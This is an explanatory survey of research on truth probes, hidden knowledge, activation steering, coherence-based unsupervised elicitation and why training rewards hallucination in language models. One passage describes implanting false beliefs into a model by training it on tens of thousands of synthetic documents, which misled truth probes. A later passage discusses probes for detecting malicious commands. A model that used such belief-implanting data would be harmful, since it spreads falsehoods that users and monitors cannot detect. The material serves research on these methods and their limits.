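Old beliefs can at least show whether probes respond to what people once thought. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 falsehoods that people of the time believed, such as that the aether exists, and 120 falsehoods on similar topics that those people would have rejected. They adjusted the probe's scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

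After the model was trained on examples of each character's speech, the probe's average score was 0.43 for falsehoods the character would have believed and 0.86 for truths the character would have accepted. Training raised the score for those falsehoods by only 0.05. Falsehoods that people of the time rejected also scored close to 0.43, so the probe doesn't seem to respond much to whether people once believed a statement. When challenged, the trained model stood by 14% of the once-believed falsehoods and 65% of the truths.

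Sturgeon and colleagues also found that the direction separating once-believed falsehoods from rejected ones was almost perpendicular to the truth direction. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two perpendicular directions can still give similar scores. They acknowledge that the probe may track how likely or coherent a statement is. Their experiment also doesn't separate truth from current expert opinion, because informed people now reject all the falsehoods it uses.

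Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that models encode as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data". In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) show what can happen when those examples are wrong. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 artificial documents that presented a false claim as fact, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Standard truth probes then mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity. A persuasive prompt could have the same effect on the probes, though the prompted model often abandoned the claim when challenged.

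The probes may still be reading what the model believes, since a person who read thousands of articles about baking cakes at 450°F would probably believe them too. But a probe that reads a model's beliefs can't correct mistakes the model learned from its training text.

The researchers also trained stricter probes on a smaller model, using both true and false implanted claims, and tested each probe on a claim left out of its training. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event set after the model's original training data ended. Even their correct results may have depended on quirks of the artificial documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

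### A sentence about its own score

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no probe can fully capture truth, however good its training data. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language expressive enough to describe its own sentences can't contain a predicate that applies to all and only its true ones.

Let t(s) be a probe's verdict on a sentence s, with 1 for true and 0 for false. English can describe the probe, so we can write this sentence, called λ:

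"The probe's verdict on this sentence is 0."

The meaning of λ makes it true exactly when t(λ) = 0. If the probe were always right, t(λ) would be 1 exactly when λ is true. Then t(λ) would be 1 exactly when it is 0, which is impossible, so no probe can be right about every sentence of English.

The proof is sound, but it shows less than the title suggests. A real probe is a fixed calculation, so it does give λ a verdict. If the verdict is 0, λ is true, and if it is 1, λ is false. Either way, the probe is wrong about λ, and anyone who sees its output can work out the right answer. As Jansma notes, the argument applies to more complicated classifiers as well as to directions. It would even apply to a human fact-checker who had to label the sentence "You will label this sentence false".

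Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps only partly. If "This sentence is not true" has the score x, it should also have the score 1 − x, so x = 1/2 is consistent. But no score works for "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5". If its score is below 0.5, the sentence is true and should score 1, and if its score is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0.

Jansma tried such sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 examples. The probe correctly classified 94% of 36 new ordinary sentences, but its scores for sentences like λ followed no clear pattern. It also classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly, so self-reference isn't a problem by itself. The contradiction arises only when a sentence's truth depends on how the probe classifies it.

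Some mathematical statements pose a similar problem, because arithmetic can encode claims about what programs do, and no program can correctly decide every such claim. But the truth of an ordinary factual sentence doesn't depend on the score a probe gives it. Canberra is the capital of Australia either way, so a probe could get every fact about capitals right without contradicting Tarski's theorem.

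## Do models use what they represent when they speak?

Suppose someone asks three language models which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The answer is Blaenavon, but each model confidently names Caerleon, another Welsh town. The first model never learned the fact, and Caerleon is a plausible guess. The second learned it and would answer correctly if the question were worded differently. The third, like the first, never learned the fact, but its activations indicate that its answer is unreliable, and this has no effect on what it writes.

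The same wrong answer can have different causes, which need different remedies. If the model lacks a fact, more training data or a web search can supply it. If the model has the fact but doesn't use it, a better prompt may be enough. If the model represents uncertainty but doesn't express it, it could be trained to answer "I don't know."

### Right answers that rarely come out

The question about Wales comes from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) put it 30 times to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the answers varied. Mistral answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once, but a probe trained to recognize correct answers scored Blaenavon higher.

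The probe read activations at the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA it detected errors with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for a method that used only the probabilities of the same tokens. When the probe chose among 30 answers to each question, accuracy rose from 63% to 71% overall, and from 11% to 53% on questions where Mistral gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but produced the right one at least once.

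The overall gain is less impressive than it looks, because choosing the most common of the 30 answers, without using activations, already gave 67% accuracy. For the base version of Mistral, the probe's choices were slightly less accurate than the model's usual answers. Probes trained on one kind of task also rarely outperformed the output probabilities on a different kind.

A follow-up by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), *Inside-Out*, defined this "hidden knowledge" precisely. It measures a model's knowledge, K, by pairing right answers with wrong ones and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, much like an AUROC for a single question. The score can come from the output, such as the answer's probability, or from a probe on the activations. Knowledge is hidden if the probe gives a clearly higher K than any output-based score. The researchers collected 1,000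 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and record labels. In three models with seven to nine billion parameters, K was on average 40% higher for the probe, with gaps from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list themselves.

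These models could therefore tell the right answer from wrong ones when someone supplied it, but almost never produced it themselves. People have the same trouble with names they recognize but can't recall.

Earlier work on two older models, GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, gives a reason for caution. Asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, a model might give "yes" a probability of 70%, while a probe gives that answer only a 10% chance of being correct. Some researchers had compared such disagreements to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, asked how often the model and the probe were both confident and contradicted each other. These are their accuracy figures for GPT-J:

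| Test | Model's own answers | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false factual claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Confident contradictions were common only on the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. On the other two tests, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. The models were often confident about answers they got wrong, while the probes gave those answers middling scores.

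The probes also learned from many labelled examples, which the models did not have. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on correct answers, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe on two of the three tests. The same concern applies to the 40% gap, since that probe learned from about 2,000 labelled questions.

### Facts that models store but don't recall

Outside researchers can't read the activations of leading commercial models, but they can compare the models' answers to differently posed questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) did this for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

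To test whether a model had stored a fact, researchers gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it continue the text or answer a question. The fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task in more than half of attempts. To test recall, they asked four questions without providing the article, two about where Oasis first played and two about which band first played at the Boardwalk. The model had to get all four right more than half the time.

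By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, the strongest models in the study, had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Writing out intermediate reasoning first reduced this to 11–12%. Missing facts were a much bigger problem for small models. The one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%.

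The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, because one success is enough to count a fact as stored and one failure is enough to count it as not recalled. But the definitions don't easily explain some of the other results. GPT-5 answered 74% of questions correctly when they reversed the order in the article, against 83% when they kept it, yet reversed questions were no harder for the models in multiple-choice form. When models designed to reason before answering did so, they also recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored.

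Calderon and colleagues suggest that the "hidden knowledge" found by probes may consist of facts that a model can produce in some contexts but not in others. If so, a better question may elicit an answer that seemed to be available only from the model's activations. The facts they tested come from an encyclopedia that developers probably favour as training data, so on other subjects, more errors may occur because the model lacks the facts.

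### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

A model that can't produce a fact could at least decline to answer. Anthropic's researchers traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, by breaking its activations into features and following how these affect one another. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and said it had no record of such a person, but when asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

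The difference arises in roughly four steps:

1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question. These features make an apology more likely.
2. An unfamiliar name activates features for unknown names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name instead activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
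4. With those suppressed, features related to the question, here about sports, determine the answer.

The model therefore refuses by default, and a familiar name suppresses the refusal. But a name can be familiar even when the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. Some of the features for known names and answers were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan.

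To test this account, the researchers activated the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Karpathy, the model eventually refused to answer. The model does use these features, but they are only part of the mechanism. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

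Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. The features responded to players, films, songs and cities. A feature for unknown names was active even for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Strengthening it made the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. Removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the feature for known names reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

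The researchers found these features in the base model, which had not been trained to refuse, and the same features controlled refusals in the assistant. Post-training seems to have connected refusal to an existing representation of whether a name is familiar. The features also affect recall. Strengthening the one for unknown names made later parts of the model draw less on the name, from which they would normally get facts about the person.

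### Steering towards truth

Features for known names influence whether a model answers, but they don't make the answer true. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) tried to change the answers themselves by shifting activations in directions associated with truth while the model was writing. It tested this on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using the 817 questions of TruthfulQA.

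They trained a separate probe for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, and kept the 48 heads whose probes best separated true answers from false ones. As the model wrote each token, they shifted the output x of every chosen head:

x′ = x + α·σ·θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength.

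The score was the share of answers that were true multiplied by the share that were informative, so a model that always wrote "I have no comment" would get zero. Steering raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. The gain depended on the direction. In LLaMA-7B, steering along the truth direction raised the score by about 12 percentage points, while steering along a random direction raised it by less than one.

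This made Vicuna, another assistant built on LLaMA, less informative and worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74%, so its share of informative answers must have fallen from about 93% to 84%. Its perplexity on web text roughly doubled, from 14 to 29.

Some of the improvement may reflect more cautious answers instead of better access to facts. When Li and colleagues gave Alpaca a list of possible answers, steering raised the share of questions where a true answer was the most probable only from 27.8% to 31.9%. With the same small set of questions to learn from, LLaMA-7B also scored higher when example questions and answers were put in the prompt (49.5%) than when it was steered (43.5%). In the later experiments by Ying and colleagues, steering changed the odds of a correct answer by only a few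 percent.

### Signals that leave the answer unchanged

A model can contain a signal that does not affect what it says. Ferrando and colleagues examined questions that a small Gemma assistant answered instead of refusing. One feature, which in ordinary text responds to unknown or undisclosed information, separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.73 before the model had written anything. In these cases, whatever doubt the feature represents did not stop the model from answering. The feature may still contribute to refusals, which the researchers excluded from this analysis.

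Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a more extreme case and worked out where the signal was lost. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, some premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

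Most of this information had reached the output. Before choosing a word, the model computes a score for each, and it answers "YES" when

m = score(YES) − score(NO)

is above zero. By itself, m separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89, but it was positive for all 1,200. Suppose m is typically about 3.5 for valid conclusions and 2.5 for invalid ones. A cutoff of zero then gives "YES" every time, while a cutoff of 3 gets most of them right. The best cutoff was in fact about 2.9, and using it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Four worked examples in the prompt did almost the same by bringing the average m close to zero. So the model's scores did depend on whether the conclusion was valid, but never enough to change the word it chose.

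In larger models, a probe added very little to the output scores. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for m. That model instead lost accuracy because 113 of its 1,200 free-form replies contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Its accuracy was 85% when it could write freely and 94% when it had to choose one of the two words.

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. In studies of freely written answers, including the one with the question about Wales, probes may therefore be detecting some things that a careful reader could see in the text.

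A small gap remained even in the logic task. Qwen3-4B answered 82 of the questions incorrectly, and a probe picked the right verdict for 63% of them. The researchers only read the activations and didn't change them, so we don't know whether this signal affects what the model writes.

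## How far does coherence lead to truth?

Most truth probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false, so they can inherit people's mistakes. Coherence seems to offer a way around this, because true statements never contradict one another and a person can often spot a contradiction without knowing the facts. A method that looked for the most coherent set of answers might therefore find the true ones, even for questions no person can answer.

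Philosophers have debated how coherence relates to truth for more than a century. They distinguish the claim that truth consists in coherence from the claim that coherence is evidence of truth.

### What truth is and how to recognize it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes a coherence theory as one on which a statement is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of statements. On the main rival, the correspondence theory, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true because of how things are in Australia. Critics of coherence theories, following Bertrand Russell's 1907 argument, object that a false statement such as "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" also coheres with some set of statements. Defenders reply that only sets people actually believe count, and nobody believes a set that fits the claim about Austen. But there is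 presumably a true answer to how many sentences Austen wrote on 17 November 1807, even though no one's beliefs settle it.

The philosopher Brand Blanshard argued that coherence can be a test of truth only if truth itself consists in coherence. If truth were a match with the world, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs could still fail to match it. Nicholas Rescher answered that this rules out coherence only as an infallible test. Coherence could still be a good but fallible sign of truth, even if truth consists in something else. Most philosophers who now defend coherence take roughly this position, called coherentism, which holds that beliefs are justified by how they fit together.

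Coherentism faces a serious problem called the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs and seems to involve no contact with the world. A carefully plotted novel contains no contradictions, and its events explain one another, but this gives us no reason to think they happened. Another novelist could write an equally coherent book that contradicts the first, and they can't both be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, most influential coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. Coherence then strengthens the support these beliefs already have.

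### Witnesses who tell the same story

The philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 how coherence could lead to truth. If several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement is strong evidence even though each report alone is weak evidence, because witnesses who were lying or mistaken would probably have told different stories.

The effect is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no question. Let r be the chance that a witness answers correctly, whichever answer is true. If n witnesses agree, and their errors are independent, then

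odds that they are right = prior odds × (r / (1 − r))ⁿ

With even odds at the start, this gives:

| Three witnesses who agree | Calculation | Chance that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 70% of the time | 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) | 93% |
| Two copied the first, who is right 70% of the time | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) | 70% |
| Independent, each right 50% of the time | 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.125) | 50% |
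| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.216) | 23% |

The three reports are equally coherent in every row. What they are worth depends on how the witnesses came to make them.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong, because independent mistakes are then less likely to match. Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, considers a crime with ten suspects, each with a 10% chance of being guilty. Suppose each witness names the culprit 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If one witness names a suspect called Smith, the chance that Smith is guilty rises to 40%. A second independent witness who names Smith raises it to 80%, and a third to 96%, even though each witness is wrong more often than right.

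Lewis thought each report needed some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would make their story credible even if the reports were worthless individually. In 2002 Erik Olsson proved that Lewis was right, given the usual definition of independence (once we know whether the story is true, one report tells us nothing more about another). Each independent report multiplies the odds by

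P(report | story is true) / P(report | story is false).

This ratio is 1 for a worthless report, and multiplying ones together always gives 1. Some philosophers have questioned these definitions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Roche thinks BonJour meant only that each report on its own leaves the story's probability at 50%. But with ten suspects, such a report has already raised the probability from 10%, so it isn't worthless, and a second would raise it to 90%.

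Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, showed that coherence can't in general be used to rank stories by how probable they are. They considered measures of coherence that depend only on the probabilities of what the witnesses say. Even when all the witnesses are independent and equally reliable, no informative measure of this kind guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more probable.

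Reports can be more coherent and yet less likely to be true. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that two reports are both true by the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose two independent witnesses, each right 70% of the time, both answer "yes" to a question. If "yes" had a 50% chance of being right before they answered, their coherence is 2 and the chance that they are right is 84%. If it had a 10% chance, their coherence is 10 but the chance that they are right is only 38%. Coherence is higher in the second case because the answer was less likely to begin with, which also makes it harder to believe.

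These theorems don't refute Lewis's argument, since another credible, independent witness still makes a story more probable. Coherence may also be a decent rule of thumb. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually more probable.

### Web pages as witnesses

A language model's training text contains both independent reports and copies. Suppose 300 websites took a bridge's opening date from the same press release. Someone counting pages would find 300 reports of the date, but they amount to only one independent report. Developers commonly remove duplicate pages before training, but a page that rewords the press release isn't a duplicate, and its wording may not reveal where the date came from. The 40,000 artificial documents that Slocum and colleagues used to teach a model false claims are an extreme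 case, because their wording varied but the claim in them had a single source.

People can also make the same error without copying one another. For example, they may independently assume that Sydney is Australia's capital because it is the largest city. When most writers share a misconception, agreement can even be evidence against the popular answer, as with the witnesses who are right 40% of the time.

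But training text also contains many reports whose errors have little in common. Census tables, court records, train timetables and travel diaries all contain mistakes, but a diarist and a census clerk have no reason to make the same mistake about where parliament meets. When such sources agree on a claim, that is good evidence that it is true. A model trained on them can therefore learn much about the world, though how often a claim appears is a poor guide to how many independent sources support it.

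### A search that uses only consistency

A model's inner states could be treated as witnesses too. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without using any labels. It works in three steps:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
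2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last.
3. Train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimizing the loss below.

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. Without the second term, a probe could reach zero loss by assigning 0.5 to every statement. The second term raises the loss for (0.5, 0.5) to 0.25, but the loss for (0.9, 0.1) to only 0.01.

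The pair (0.1, 0.9) also has a loss of 0.01. Reversing every answer doesn't change the loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2%, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often, and a probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%. Adding wrongly answered questions to the prompt of one model, UnifiedQA, lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not reduce the accuracy of CCS, which was 82.1% before and 83.8% after.

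Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a team at Google DeepMind proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is

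[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.

One of the two probabilities is always 0, so the second term is also 0. A probe that answers "yes" whenever the number of letters is even therefore gets the same perfect score as a probe that is right about everything. The same problem arises with the alternative novels, which can all be equally consistent.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe may be unable to count letters, for example. So Farquhar and colleagues also tested CCS by using it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. In many training runs, the probe instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

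When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the CCS probe predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's, though it may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. CCS also tended to agree with a standard method that ignores consistency and picks the direction along which the activations vary most. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever is most prominent in the activations, which in ordinary datasets is sometimes the right answer.

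### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), demands much more coherence. It labels a whole dataset at once, looking for labels that a base model can predict from one another. For examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score is

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

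where α sets the balance between the two parts. This deals with the probe that counts letters. If labels depended on the number of letters, a base model shown all but one of them would probably have no idea what the last should be. If they follow mathematical correctness, it can often tell.

The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labelled "true". It keeps a change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so that early mistakes don't become permanent.

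Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. They compared the results with CCS and with training on labels from people or from the benchmark:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognizing common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

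In another task, ICM was about 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts had a male author, while people were 60% accurate. The researchers also used ICM labels in training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score matched that of an assistant trained with human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse ones on maths and code. These scores came from another model trained to judge responses, so they don't directly measure truth.

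ICM did no better than guessing on a task designed to be impossible for it. The researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but asked the model only which poem was better. ICM failed because nothing in the model connected quality with the sun. A method like this can only find a pattern that the model already associates with the task.

The strongest result in the table is also doubtful. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels. The original paper describes the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but according to Shrivastava and colleagues, it grouped the answers to each question by whether they were right. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about Europe's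 biggest city that isn't a capital, so the rule required them to have the same label. A model that recognized one obvious error would then label the other three correctly too.

They also found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. Putting randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Random labels don't indicate which answers are true, so much of the improvement must have come from making the task clearer. Reusing the model's predictions as new examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap.

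ICM's published code, run on the pairs of replies, produced labels that reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Someone without the correct labels would not have known when to stop the run.

### When coherence is informative

A model can become more coherent without becoming more likely to give the right answer. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) proves that making a model's answers agree across paraphrases, while changing them as little as possible, moves it closer to an ideal model that is itself coherent. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 in one wording of a question and 0.4 in another. The nearest coherent model, by squared distance, gives 0.3 in both. This change reduces the squared distance from a model that always answers "Canberra" from 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 to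 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. It also reduces the squared distance from a model that never answers "Canberra", from 0.20 to 0.18, because that model is coherent too.

The information about which answer is right must therefore come from somewhere else. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace it to pretraining. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the whole set:

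log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

They prove that favouring coherent answers in this sense helps when the pretrained model's probabilities closely approximate the process that generates the correct answers. This condition is much like Lewis's requirement that each witness have some credibility, which here comes from pretraining.

Coherence among a model's answers, like agreement among witnesses, is evidence of truth only under certain conditions. The initial judgements must favour true answers over false ones, and their errors must be independent enough not to reinforce one another. The search for coherent answers must also distinguish truth from other patterns that fit the questions, such as what most people believe.

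Real questions often break these conditions. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several other methods on datasets designed to be difficult in this way. The paper replaced ICM with a method that needs less compute and repeatedly reuses the model's own predictions, so the results don't apply directly to ICM. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a maths problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. On political statements, nearly every method's labels matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy.

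The methods also had trouble with questions that have no factual answer. Given a mixture of maths solutions and claims about what governments ought to do, they assigned about as much confidence to the political claims as to the maths.

A few labels from an easier task sometimes helped. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe only on labelled comparisons of numbers, then used it to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, while no method that learned from unlabelled commands exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of those commands were safe. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe scored only 0.67. The researchers could measure this difference because they knew which commands were malicious, but without such labels, a method can find the wrong pattern without anyone noticing.

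## What do next-word prediction and test scores reward?

Searching for coherent answers can only help if a model already favours true answers to some extent, and any such preference comes from training. But next-word prediction can favour a confident falsehood because it rewards a model for matching what people wrote, and most tests can too because they reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones.

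### Matching the text

Pretraining reduces a model's loss, which is the average of −log P over all tokens, where P is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Suppose 70% of texts continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney", and nothing earlier in the text indicates which will follow. A model that gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30% has an average loss of 0.61 on that word, using natural logarithms. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is closer to the truth but has a higher average loss, 1.39.

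OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text doesn't label statements as true or false. Learning a fact still helps with prediction when many texts depend on it. For example, a model that has learned where Australia's parliament meets can better predict news reports, timetables and encyclopedia entries.

A model can also predict better by tracking whether a text is reliable, as the toy network of Ravfogel and colleagues did. In their data, this reduces a model's prediction loss on the next fact by up to one bit if half the texts are true, but by only 0.08 bits if 99% are. In real news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they are only indirect evidence about false statements.

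Errors that follow a pattern are harder for pretraining to remove. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the errors could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when they all came from one consistent false rule. With the consistent rule, models with up to three billion parameters also showed no preference for the truth. (A different kind of false rule gave 56%, so consistency doesn't fully explain the results.) When the false rule appeared in 60% of the examples, models favoured the false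 answer in 72% of pairs. This fits the example of the witnesses, whose agreement is only informative if their errors are independent.

### From writing to judging

A model can also produce falsehoods after training on text that contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove this by comparing two tasks, writing a valid response and judging whether a response is valid. The paper first circulated in September 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. Three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI. The comparison takes three steps:

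1. Divide all the plausible responses to a question into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors.
2. Make a test for judging. Half of its examples come from the same source as the training text, which contains no errors, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the judge. A response passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

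If the judge is wrong on a share J of the test, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least

2J − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses that pass and their total probability in the source of the training text.

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it passes an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If it fails a valid response, the model gives that response too little probability. A calibrated model must still give the failed responses the same total probability they have in the source. The valid responses among them can hold very little of that total, so most of it must go to errors.

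Suppose the model has never encountered a particular person's birthday, and writers always give the date when the subject comes up. The model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. As a judge, it therefore rejects every date, including the true birthday, so J = 1/2. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and δ is zero, so the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

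A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. The theorem allows this because the model puts all its probability on a response that writers in this example never give, which makes δ equal to 1. So the theorem shows that a model can't avoid hallucination on such questions while also matching the text, not that hallucination is inevitable.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use this to predict error rates for arbitrary facts like birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share also estimates the chance that the next birthday to come up is missing from the text. A calibrated base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors come from the missing birthdays, and the birthdays that appear once are used only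 to estimate how often missing ones come up.

With s for the share of facts that appear once and N for the number of training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates, the two middle terms together subtract only about two percentage points. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum, so the bound can't be much higher.

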